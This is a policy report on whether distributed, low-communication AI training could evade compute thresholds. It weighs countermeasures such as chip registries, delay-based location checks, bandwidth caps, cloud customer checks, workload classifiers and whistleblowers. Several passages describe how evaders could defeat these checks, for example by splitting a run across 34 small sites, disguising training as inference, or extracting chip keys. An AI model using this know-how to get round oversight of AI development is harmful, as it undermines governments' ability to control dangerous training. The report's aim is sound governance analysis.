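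However, knowing who owns the chips does not reveal who uses them. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, and OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the capacity they train on. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the rest serves other customers and purposes. A short list of owners therefore helps only if the cloud companies on it can tell what their customers are doing. The ownership estimates also leave out chips smuggled into China despite export controls.

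Transformer itself expected reinforcement learning to weaken the argument further, because most of the machines in such a run need neither a large facility nor fast links to one another. Someone still has to buy their chips, so the part of the argument about ownership applies to them too.

### Why thresholds could lose force

In his Hyperdimensional article, Dean Ball doubted compute thresholds even before he considered scattered hardware. He wrote it in autumn 2024, shortly after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on frontier AI. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies, and legislators have to raise it to spare them. But developers also learn to do more with the same amount of computing, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those that originally caused concern. Ball's example was GPT-4, which he described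 as having 1.8 trillion parameters. Within 18 months, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on important tests.

Newer chips and lower precision add to this problem by shrinking the site that a given run needs. According to Epoch AI's figures, about 80 of Nvidia's newer GB200 NVL72 racks could complete the 10^26 FLOP run at 8-bit precision. They would draw 16 MW and cost about $240 million, compared with 40 MW and $1 billion for the H100s at 16-bit precision. Lower precision accounts for about 20 of the 24 MW saved and the newer chips for the rest, but a threshold set in FLOP does not reflect either change.

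Ball also had doubts because of reasoning models, which improve when they use more computing on each answer. A training threshold doesn't cover that computing. He thought OpenAI's first such models, o1-preview and o1-mini, would probably have fallen outside SB 1047.

Ball's argument about decentralized training concerned "know your customer" rules, which would require data centers to verify their customers' identities. Applying such rules to every customer would be a heavy burden, so SB 1047 applied them only to customers who used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. Hyperdimensional points out that such a limit also shows developers exactly how to avoid the rules, by spreading training across perhaps three or four facilities and staying below the limit at each. Ball was not very worried that the leading companies would do this, but he was worried that other developers would.

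Ball acknowledged that the technology might not allow his scenario. He wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether one run could use data centers with different owners, or different types of chip. Within weeks, INTELLECT-1 showed that the first was possible, using servers from 30 companies and individuals. Google has since mixed two generations of its TPU chips in one run without losing quality, and Pluralis has trained on a variety of gaming and professional cards. Google's run did not approach the frontier, and the others were far below any legal threshold. These runs make Ball's scenario more plausible but do not show that it would work at 10^26 FLOP.

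His objection applies mainly to rules that measure each facility's computing separately. If a threshold counts the whole run, as the European and Californian ones do, dividing the run among facilities creates an enforcement problem that a different threshold would not solve.

Ball concluded more broadly that governments should stop assuming they can control AI development and should instead prepare society for its effects. He feared that strict controls would drive development underground, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. The evidence on distributed training only partly supports that view. The companies training the largest models are building gigawatt campuses that anyone can photograph, and a threshold can still impose duties on them even if it fails to catch a determined evader.

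### Public runs are easy to find and hard to stop

A volunteer run has to advertise for participants. Covenant-72B's participants had public identities on a blockchain, and Pluralis published a dashboard showing its run's computing capacity. A monitor could learn more about a run from such sources, or by joining with one machine, than from any satellite image. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the organizers would have to recruit nearly 100 times the hardware that supplied Covenant-72B's updates.

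Stopping a public run could be much harder than finding it. Kryś and colleagues use the term "shutdownability" for the ability to halt the training or use of a model that turns out to be dangerous. They are most concerned about fully peer-to-peer networks, in which the machines assign work to one another, check it with cryptographic proofs and bring new machines up to date. If some machines disappeared, the others would reorganize and carry on, and an authority would have no central server to switch off or company to hold responsible.

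No training network yet operates entirely without central points of control. A court could probably have interrupted the training of Covenant-72B with an order to Covenant AI or to Cloudflare, which stored the updates. Such central points make today's public runs easier to stop, and developers are working to remove them.

However, an interruption might be temporary. Every Covenant-72B participant held a complete copy of the model, so any of them could have saved the weights and tried to continue training with a new group. INTELLECT-1 had machines on three continents, so an order from one government would not have bound contributors elsewhere. A Pluralis run would be harder to resume, because a new group would need machines that together held every layer of the model.

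Many supporters of decentralized training regard this resilience as an advantage. Pluralis's 2024 essay lists guaranteed access to base models among the benefits. A network that can guarantee access against a company's wishes can probably do so against a regulator's too. According to Kryś and colleagues, people in the field recognize the lack of an off switch as a problem but have no clear solution.

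Governments may still have some influence after training ends. Running a powerful model for many users takes specialized chips, which are mostly in large data centers, so a government could act against the companies that host the model. Kryś and colleagues expect this influence to weaken too, because startups are also developing ways to run models across scattered machines.

Whether a government should try to stop a public run depends on what the model can do. Kryś and colleagues suggest that intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized projects stay well behind the frontier and defenses against misuse improve in the meantime. They also see benefits, since people might contribute private data that they would never give to a large company, and collectively owned models could limit the concentration of power. Epoch AI expects public runs to trail the frontier by a moderate distance. It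 concludes that enforcement relying on large data centers can reach only models beyond what public runs can produce, and that this threshold rises as the runs grow.

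## Tracking chips and small clusters instead of large buildings

Spreading a training run over many small sites makes the buildings hard to find, but the developer still has to get the chips and usually needs more of them. In the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run, using 1,000 sites would take nearly four times as many chips in total as using one. A monitor could therefore track the chips instead of looking for buildings.

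In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend this approach. They argue that distributed training lets many data centers act as one, that secret data centers may be hard to detect, and that the narrow supply chain makes chips easier to monitor. They also recommend monitoring data centers, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable. Their report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman also works. MIRI has produced much of the detailed work on small clusters.

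### A limit of 16 chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by another MIRI team, proposes the strictest rules. It drafts a treaty, led by the United States and China, that aims to stop anyone from building AI far more intelligent than humans until researchers know how to do so safely. The team acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

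The draft has two thresholds for training compute. The table applies them to runs described earlier.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Pluralis-13B |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | INTELLECT-1, Pluralis-8B, Consilience 40B, Covenant-72B |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | DeepSeek V3, Marin's 535-billion-parameter run |

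A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many. A treaty can't undo those releases, but it could limit how much anyone improves the models.

Runs in the middle range need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present at the training facility. A company with one data center could arrange that. Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants over its lifetime, so the requirement would probably have ended the run even though it used only half the compute at which the ban begins.

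To stop developers from ignoring these thresholds, the draft also requires owners to declare any "covered chip cluster" and keep it in a monitored facility. A cluster qualifies if it has more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity. In operations per second at 16-bit precision, that is

16 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16.

The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was 10^20, about 6,300 times higher. If it refers to 8-bit operations, as in the earlier comparison, the ratio is about 3,200.

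The draft also drops the order's requirement that the chips share one data center and very fast networking. It counts chips as a cluster if they are in the same place, if the machines have more than 25 Gbit/s of bandwidth between them, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Two small sites training one model over household connections would count as a single cluster under the last condition, but a monitor would still have to discover that they were working together.

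Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 chips partly because of how long an illegal training run would take. At 8-bit precision and 50 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP in two years. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit. But clusters this small would be hard to find. They expect data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

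The limit would already apply to some volunteers. Each Covenant-72B participant had at least eight B200s, each with a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each participant would have had to declare its server. An INTELLECT-1 participant would not have had to, because its ordinary eight-chip server used H100s, an older generation of chip.

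Many universities would also have to declare their clusters. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored data center and use them remotely. The team doesn't consider this too burdensome, because customers of cloud companies already use chips remotely, but it might be for a laboratory that handles confidential data.

The 16-chip limit doesn't prevent illegal runs by itself. Rahman calculates that two sites with 16 H100s each could exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years, using $1.6 million of hardware.

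Better training methods would also weaken the cluster limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering equally capable models, the limit would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 H100-equivalents to less than one in about two and a half years. Consumer computers would eventually exceed it. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring those computers morally undesirable and possibly infeasible, which is one reason their draft also restricts research into better training methods.

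### Counting memory as well as speed

A cluster can be slow and still hold a large model. Rahman gives the example of 50 older A100 chips, which together are slightly slower than 16 H100s but have 4,000 GB of memory instead of 1,280 GB. If the limit covered only speed, a developer could put 50 A100s at every site without declaring them. Each site could then train a model with about 240 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion on 16 H100s.

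Rahman therefore proposed in 2026 that a cluster should count if it exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. The draft agreement now includes the 1,280 GB memory limit.

With less memory at each site, an evader would have to train a smaller model or split each replica between sites. Rahman estimates that the evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 percent more. That would raise Rahman's earlier estimate of $31 million to about $46 million.

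A government would be unlikely to rely on a $15 million cost increase to stop a determined developer. The extra sites probably matter more, because each one needs premises, equipment and staff who might reveal the project.

Faster links could also reduce the extra cost. The $31 million estimate assumes 100 Mbps connections and sites with 16 GH200 chips, which together have 2,304 GB of memory. With links of 300 Mbps or 1 Gbit/s, the cheapest arrangement in Rahman's results already uses 16 H100s per site, which exactly meets the memory limit. At 300 Mbps, such a run costs $19 million. These arrangements produce somewhat weaker models by Rahman's measure, so a developer concerned with quality would still want more memory.

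Rahman expects the memory limit to burden few others, since research workstations and standard 640 GB servers, such as those with eight H100s, fall below it. But a server with eight B200s has about 1,500 GB, which is over the limit. As new chips gain memory, a fixed limit will cover more ordinary machines.

### Recording who owns each chip

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is, but not what it computes. It would be updated whenever someone sells, moves or scraps a chip.

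The draft agreement contains a more limited register. Governments would have 120 days to find and list their covered clusters. The list would include the chips' locations, types, serial numbers and connections, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that an owner couldn't report working chips as scrap and keep them.

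This register leaves out groups of chips below the limit, which a developer would use to split up a training run. Governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone gathers unregistered chips into a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every chip as powerful as an H100 but left this out of their proposal. They expect few such chips to be unaccounted for once governments have listed the larger clusters, and they count on whistleblowers to help find the rest.

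A registry of every chip would be much more useful against distributed training. If 34 companies each bought 16 chips, none would exceed the cluster limit, but an authority could use the registry to check whether the same people were behind the purchases.

Rahman rates a registry with location checks as one of the best countermeasures, but describes it as a future system. New chips would be easier to track, since few factories make them. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared cluster.

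Chips already sold are harder to track. Governments could require owners to report them, then compare the reports with distributors' sales records. Scher and colleagues reject ignoring old chips until new ones outnumber them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

Rahman's cheapest 10^25 FLOP run over 100 Mbps links uses 544 chips, with 16 at each of 34 sites. A registry that accounted for 99.9 percent of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents would still miss about 15,700, enough for nearly 30 such runs. Most of the missing chips would probably be spread among unrelated owners, so one developer would have trouble collecting them. Even so, a registry is far better at ruling out very large secret runs than smaller ones.

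Smuggling adds to the gap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. That would be 40,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price Rahman uses for an H100. A developer could also combine registered chips with old, unregistered ones, because low-communication methods can use several types of hardware in one training run.

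### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A location check can test whether a registered chip is where its owner claims. In the most common design, a trusted "landmark" server sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures how long the reply takes.

A signal in optical fiber can travel at most 2,000 kilometers in 10 milliseconds, so if a chip's reply arrives in that time, the round trip puts the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A chip moved 2,600 kilometers away would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fiber. Using several servers in different places narrows the area further.

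An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster. Network congestion and indirect routes also add delay, so a chip in the right place may fail the check. Reliable checks therefore need repeated measurements from trusted servers close to the chips.

Satellite navigation is less suitable. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that an attacker can fake GPS signals and that real ones often don't reach chips inside data centers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also concludes that delay-based methods look most promising.

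But their precision is limited. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) describes a system for locating computers on the internet even when some participants report false measurements. The system located computers to within 100 kilometers across a large part of the area it covered. A circle with that radius covers about 31,000 square kilometers. That precision is usually enough to tell whether a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not to identify the building it is in.

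Rahman argues that location checks on a high enough share of chips would make illicit distributed training impossible, because authorities could track down the sites and would notice if many chips stopped replying. This seems too optimistic, because sixteen chips in a rented office would pass every check if the owner had registered them there, and their location wouldn't reveal that they were training a model with chips elsewhere. The checks mainly keep a registry accurate, and an authority would still need to find out who controls the sites and what the chips are doing.

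The technology for tracking chips partly exists. According to Transformer, modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, and developers have demonstrated delay-based location checks on H100s. The technology site Parameter reports that Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's approximate location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers.

Among chips already sold, the demonstration shows that H100s can be tracked without new hardware, but Rahman notes that many older types lack the necessary firmware, the basic software built into a device. Even owners of suitable chips could refuse to install an update unless the law required it.

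An owner with physical access could also try to extract the secret key that a chip uses to prove its identity. Another computer could then use the key to reply from the approved location. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small tests, but these are weak evidence of how it would perform with millions.

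### Licenses that expire and fixed sets of chips

A failed location check only gives an authority a reason to investigate, while offline licensing would directly limit use of the chip. Each chip would stop working when its license expired unless the authority renewed it, so an owner who hid a chip could use it only until then.

The chip checks only whether its license is valid. The authority would need other information, such as a registry entry or an inspection, to decide whether to renew the license. Licensing would therefore work best together with the other measures.

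It would also let whoever issues the licenses switch off other people's computers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with tools that both check compliance and enforce it, and suggests that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. Under the draft treaty, for instance, neither the United States nor China would want the other to be able to shut down its data centers unilaterally.

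A "fixed set" would let each chip communicate at high speed only with an approved group of chips, often called a pod, and much more slowly with everything else. The hardware would check the identity of the chips at the other end of each connection and the speed of the traffic. This is meant to let a small group run a model for customers while preventing thousands of groups from combining into a training cluster.

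According to Rahman, current chips have neither mechanism, and many chips already in use can't gain either one through an update. Those chips would stay outside the system for as long as they are in use.

Other MIRI researchers are more hopeful about adding such controls to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that could control which other chips an AI chip exchanges data with. A protective case would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. They wrote in 2024 that one version could probably be ready in less than two years and that owners could then add it to chips they already had.

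A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure on-chip controls. Using an earlier study's estimates, they expected ideal versions to take another two to five years, although weaker ones might be possible within months. They thought retrofitting might take one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were, so a retrofit program would need a good registry first.

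### How low a bandwidth limit would have to be

Rahman writes that a fixed set would directly block the communication that DiLoCo needs. That depends on how much slow traffic the rules allow between groups.

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on this traffic especially promising. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and just enough external bandwidth to send and receive text. Customers could use a model running on the group, but the group couldn't exchange gradients with other groups fast enough to train efficiently.

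The settings of the Covenant-72B run show how low such a limit would have to be. Each participant had about 18 H100-equivalents and took 20 minutes to complete 30 inner steps. A group of 128 H100s is about seven times as fast, so it would complete them in just under three minutes, or 5.7 seconds per step.

If the group used ordinary data parallelism, it would have to send 72 billion gradient values, at 32 bits each, after every step:

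72 × 10^9 × 32 / 5.7 ≈ 4 × 10^11 bits per second, or about 400 Gbit/s.

Serving customers takes far less bandwidth. Generating one token with this model takes about 144 billion operations. If the chips reached 10 percent of their peak speed, they would generate about 88,000 tokens per second. At 32 bits per token, that is 2.8 Mbps.

| Use of the 128 chips | Outgoing traffic | Compared with serving text |
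|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 400 Gbit/s | 140,000 times |
| Synchronizing every 30 steps, uncompressed | 13.5 Gbit/s | 4,800 times |
| Synchronizing every 30 steps, compressed 146-fold | 92 Mbps | 33 times |
| Synchronizing every 500 steps, compressed 146-fold | 5.5 Mbps | 2 times |
| Serving text | 2.8 Mbps | – |

Almost any bandwidth limit would work against data parallelism. A limit of 1 Gbit/s, hundreds of times what the text service needs, would still slow such training by a factor of about 400. But the same limit wouldn't slow the outgoing updates of a run with Covenant-72B's settings.

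The limit would have to be well below 92 Mbps to hinder that run. At 10 Mbps, each compressed update would take 26 minutes to send after less than three minutes of computing, so the chips would do useful work only about a tenth of the time. The developer could still finish on schedule by using roughly ten times as many chips, but the run would be much more expensive.

If developers could synchronize every 500 steps with the same compression, even 10 Mbps would be enough for their outgoing updates. Nobody has shown that this works for a large model, and in the SparseLoCo tests, heavy compression noticeably reduced quality at an interval of only 50 steps. But a limit low enough to stop a run that synchronized every 500 steps would leave little bandwidth for the text service.

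Incoming traffic is easier for regulators to target. At 10 Mbps, a Covenant-72B participant would need more than eight hours to download the 37 GB of updates it received each round. A developer could shrink the download by using fewer groups or by combining the updates before sending them on.

A limit of 10 Mbps would also obstruct reinforcement learning. INTELLECT-2's contributors needed a new copy of its weights about every 20 minutes, and at 10 Mbps each copy would take almost 14 hours to arrive.

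The bandwidth limit would have to depend on the size of the group. Sixteen H100s compute an eighth as fast as 128, so they could train with Covenant-72B's settings while sending data at only about 12 Mbps. A limit of 10 Mbps for 128 chips allows each chip about 80 kilobits per second. Model size matters less, because doubling the number of parameters doubles both the size of the update and the computing time, so the required speed stays the same if the batch size is unchanged. Larger batches lower the required speed because the chips compute for longer between exchanges.

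Such a tight limit would affect legitimate users. A service that accepted long documents, images or video would need much more bandwidth than one that only wrote text, and researchers would struggle to move datasets. Regulators could allow exceptions, but each one would make it easier to hide updates.

Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough to enforce a bandwidth limit. Inspectors would need physical access to control and monitor the connections, but they wouldn't need to see anyone's code. The method could therefore work with chips already sold if their owners had declared them, but an undeclared group of 16 chips would still have an ordinary internet connection.

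### Chip tracking in Congress

U.S. lawmakers have pursued chip tracking mainly to stop smuggling to China. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

Accounts of that version differ. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, based on a release from another House committee, states that the bill would require location verification. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill would not force companies to build location tracking or remote shutdown into their chips and would instead accept some existing security practices.

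By November, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act and two related measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

Support grew that month amid scrutiny of Nvidia and one of its major customers, the Singapore data center company Megaspeed. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

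On December 3, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to include all three measures in the final defense bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign the bill almost regardless of what it contained.

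The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies may therefore be able to comply by keeping and checking records instead of measuring signal delays. Eastland also reports that on November 30 Nvidia announced it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for US government audits. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

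A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected to people who report illegal exports. It passed the Senate in 2026 and went to the House, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

All these measures concern exports or foreign access to American technology. A developer who bought 544 chips legally and spread them over 34 sites inside the United States would not have to register any of them under these bills.

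## Watching networks, cloud customers and people

Even where no law requires a developer to register its chips, other people would see parts of a 34-site project like this one. Internet companies would carry its training updates, suppliers would sell it racks and cooling units, and its staff would know at least some of what it was doing. If the developer rented chips instead, cloud companies would have records of its work.

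### Cloud companies and their customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who use very large amounts of computing. The companies would also keep records and report high-risk customers. Officials would keep adjusting the computing threshold so that the rules applied to frontier developers but not to most other customers.

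None of the laws described earlier now imposes such a duty. Executive Order 14110 would have led to reporting rules for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 put their duties on model developers, so they don't require cloud companies to report a customer's large training run.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that one company can fairly easily notice a training run spread across several of its own data centers, because it sees the whole account. Combining the records of several companies is much harder.

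Dividing a run among companies gets harder as the run grows. Suppose every cloud company had to report any customer who used 10^25 FLOP. A customer trying to stay below that limit everywhere would need at least 11 companies for a run of 10^26 FLOP and more than 100 for a run of 10^27. Few companies have that much capacity to rent. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, two companies would be enough for a run slightly above it. A lower limit therefore makes evasion harder, but cloud companies would also have to report more ordinary customers.

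Even companies that shared their records would need to know which workloads were training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) identifies this requirement as a weakness in the defense Seferis and Fist proposed in 2025, when they argued that authorities could detect divided runs. If customers can disguise training as other work, the companies won't know which records to compare.

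### What internet providers could see

Most internet traffic is encrypted. A provider can see how much data a customer exchanges, when, and with which addresses, but can't read the contents.

Ordinary data parallelism sends so much data that its traffic would stand out, but low-communication training sends much less. INTELLECT-1's servers trained for 38 minutes between exchanges, and Rahman estimates that a run of more than 10^25 FLOP could use less than 40 Mbps at each site. By comparison, the average American household connection can download at 310 Mbps and upload at 57 Mbps.

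That comparison may make the traffic look more ordinary than it is, since few households use their connections at full speed all day. A site exchanging data at 40 Mbps around the clock would move 432 GB a day. A provider could notice that at a private house, but it would stand out much less at an office that makes backups or handles video.

Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider had 5 million business customers, and its test flagged all 34 sites of an illegal training run and one in a thousand innocent customers. It would flag about 5,000 innocent customers along with the 34 sites. Investigators would need other evidence, such as chip purchases, to decide where to look.

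Published assessments are pessimistic for these reasons. Rahman thinks traffic monitoring is likely to be ineffective, although more research might find a workable method. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers but warns that competent adversaries might evade detection. As an alternative, it suggests giving the job to intelligence agencies.

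Slower internet connections would raise the cost of scattered training, but Rahman also rejects limits on connections to homes and offices. There are too many customers to audit, and a fast connection costs very little compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips. A limit low enough to matter would slow everyone's internet far below present speeds.

Public runs are an exception, because a monitor who knows where participants upload their updates, such as the storage service used for Covenant-72B, could look for connections to that address.

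### Telling whether a cluster is training

An authority with access to a cluster can try to work out what the chips are doing without reading the owner's code or data, because training differs physically from running a finished model. In training, the backward pass uses more energy than the forward pass, and each step ends with an update to the weights.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested a classifier that uses physical signals from the hardware. It first checks whether the work is AI, then whether it is training or inference (running a finished model). It correctly identified undisguised training 94 to 100 percent of the time, at a threshold where it never labeled genuine inference or non-AI work as training.

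Disguised training was harder to recognize. The researchers tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with openly fine-tuning the same model, so a developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same training. After the researchers hardened the classifier, it caught one kind of disguise at least 99 percent of the time but another only 48 to 88 percent of the time. The classifier did worse on new disguises than on new models, so even one that does well in tests could miss training that is disguised in a new way.

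Low-communication training doesn't remove these signals, because each replica still updates its weights at every inner step. A classifier could detect that a small site was training a model, but it couldn't tell whether the site was training its own small model or part of a much larger one. If a machine only generated attempts for reinforcement learning, the classifier would label its work as inference.

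*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists classifying workloads reliably while protecting customers' information as an unsolved problem. Scher and Thiergart expect power readings and similar measurements to be unreliable when a government is trying to deceive the verifier. Temporary access to the code would help, because the verifier could record the measurements that known workloads produce on the same chips.

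In a more thorough method called compute accounting, the owner declares everything its chips have done, and a verifier checks the declarations by repeating randomly chosen parts of that work on trusted machines. The verifier then calculates whether enough unexplained chip time remains for a prohibited run.

For example, 1,000 H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier can account for 700,000, the remaining 20,000 would allow

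20,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP

at 40 percent of peak speed. That is about half of INTELLECT-1's training compute. One hundred such data centers would together have 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for, close to the total for DeepSeek V3. A gap of less than 3 percent may be tolerable at a single site, but low-communication methods could let a developer combine the gaps.

### Staff, suppliers and money

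Unlike satellites and sensors, an employee can tell an authority what a project is for. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes between 10 and 30 percent of the resulting penalties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which three people reported that Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion of customers' money a day. The company settled for $415 million, and the three shared $83 million.

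A similar program for AI might pay much less. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, so an award of 10 to 30 percent would be at most $100,000 to $300,000, a modest sum for someone risking a career in AI. The European Union relies on protection instead of awards. According to Scher and colleagues, the AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it.

Large AI projects have many potential witnesses. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out many who built and maintained the data centers. An illegal project could employ far fewer researchers, especially as AI systems take over more of the programming, but spreading the hardware out creates other work. Someone has to find premises, sign leases, arrange electricity and cooling, and install and repair the machines.

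Rahman cites Meta's rate of one hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours when it trained Llama 3.1. At that rate, 544 chips would have a failure about every four days, or roughly 190 in two years. A run with 625 sites of 50 chips each would have one about every hour and a half. Technicians could fix some failures remotely, but others would require visits to widely scattered buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, however, that smaller facilities each leave less evidence because they employ fewer people and have a lower public profile. A scattered operation leaves less to find at any one site, but it gives an authority more places, suppliers and people from which to get a first lead.

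If each person involved had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 39 percent with 50 people and 95 percent with 300. The real chances could be much lower. A landlord or electrician may know only that a customer has installed computers in an office, and loyal colleagues don't decide independently.

Rahman argues that the risk of discovery grows the longer a project runs. Finishing sooner takes more chips and sites, which costs more and creates more witnesses, so a developer can't reduce the risks from time and from witnesses at once.

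Banks and customs officials could supply other leads. American banks already report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network. Wasil and colleagues cite one report that helped uncover an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They suggest asking banks to flag unusual purchases of AI hardware and comparing those reports with import records.

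At the prices Rahman uses, sixteen GH200 chips cost about $450,000, an ordinary purchase for many businesses. All 544 would cost about $15 million, which is more noticeable if one company pays for them. Shell companies could make the purchases look unrelated, and investigators would have to find out who owned the companies. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, so investigators couldn't identify every buyer from existing sales records.

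Financial evidence has received relatively little attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Five include whistleblower protection, but only two include financial intelligence and only two include identity checks on cloud customers.

These methods work better against a company than against a state. A government can choose staff it trusts, watch their communications and punish their families if they talk. It can put chips in military buildings and pay for them from a secret budget, and it controls the customs and electricity records that another country would want to see. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews in case an employer prevents its staff from contacting inspectors, but a hostile government would have to agree to them, and inspectors would have to know whom to interview.

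### Short-notice inspections

A visit can settle questions that records don't answer. Inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with a registry, look for signs of tampering and question the staff. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" when they suspect a violation. Six of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include something similar for AI.

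Countries may agree to only a few visits, as they did in nuclear arms control. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections began in 2011 and stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia later refused to resume them.

Eighteen visits a year can deter cheating when both sides have declared a small number of bases, but the same number of random visits would do little against small computing sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 100 kW. If 34 illegal sites were hidden among 10,000 facilities, 18 random inspections would have about a 6 percent chance of finding any of them. The true chance would be lower, since 16 chips draw only about 20 kW and could be in a building that nobody lists as a data center.

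Inspectors would therefore need a fairly precise tip from one of the other sources. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometers for signs of an explosion. A location check accurate to 100 kilometers would leave them about 31 times that area to search, with potentially thousands of offices in it.

### Six layers of verification

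*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, combines many of these methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement without the other five. A complete layer would confirm that owners' declarations about their AI work are true and that the work follows the rules. It would also rule out hidden collections of chips and undeclared work on known chips.

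The last column of the table considers a run divided among many small sites.

| Layer | Evidence | Effect of scattering the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Small, if every chip has secure features |
| Network taps | Samples of data exchanged between chips | Large, because each site needs trusted equipment |
| Physical sensors | Power use and other measurements, compared with declared work | Large, because each site needs sensors and small errors add up |
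| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Mixed, with fewer witnesses per site but more in total |
| Interviews | Staff answers to inspectors' questions | Mixed, because inspectors must first identify the staff |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and computer intrusions | Mixed, because small sites leave fewer clues but must coordinate |

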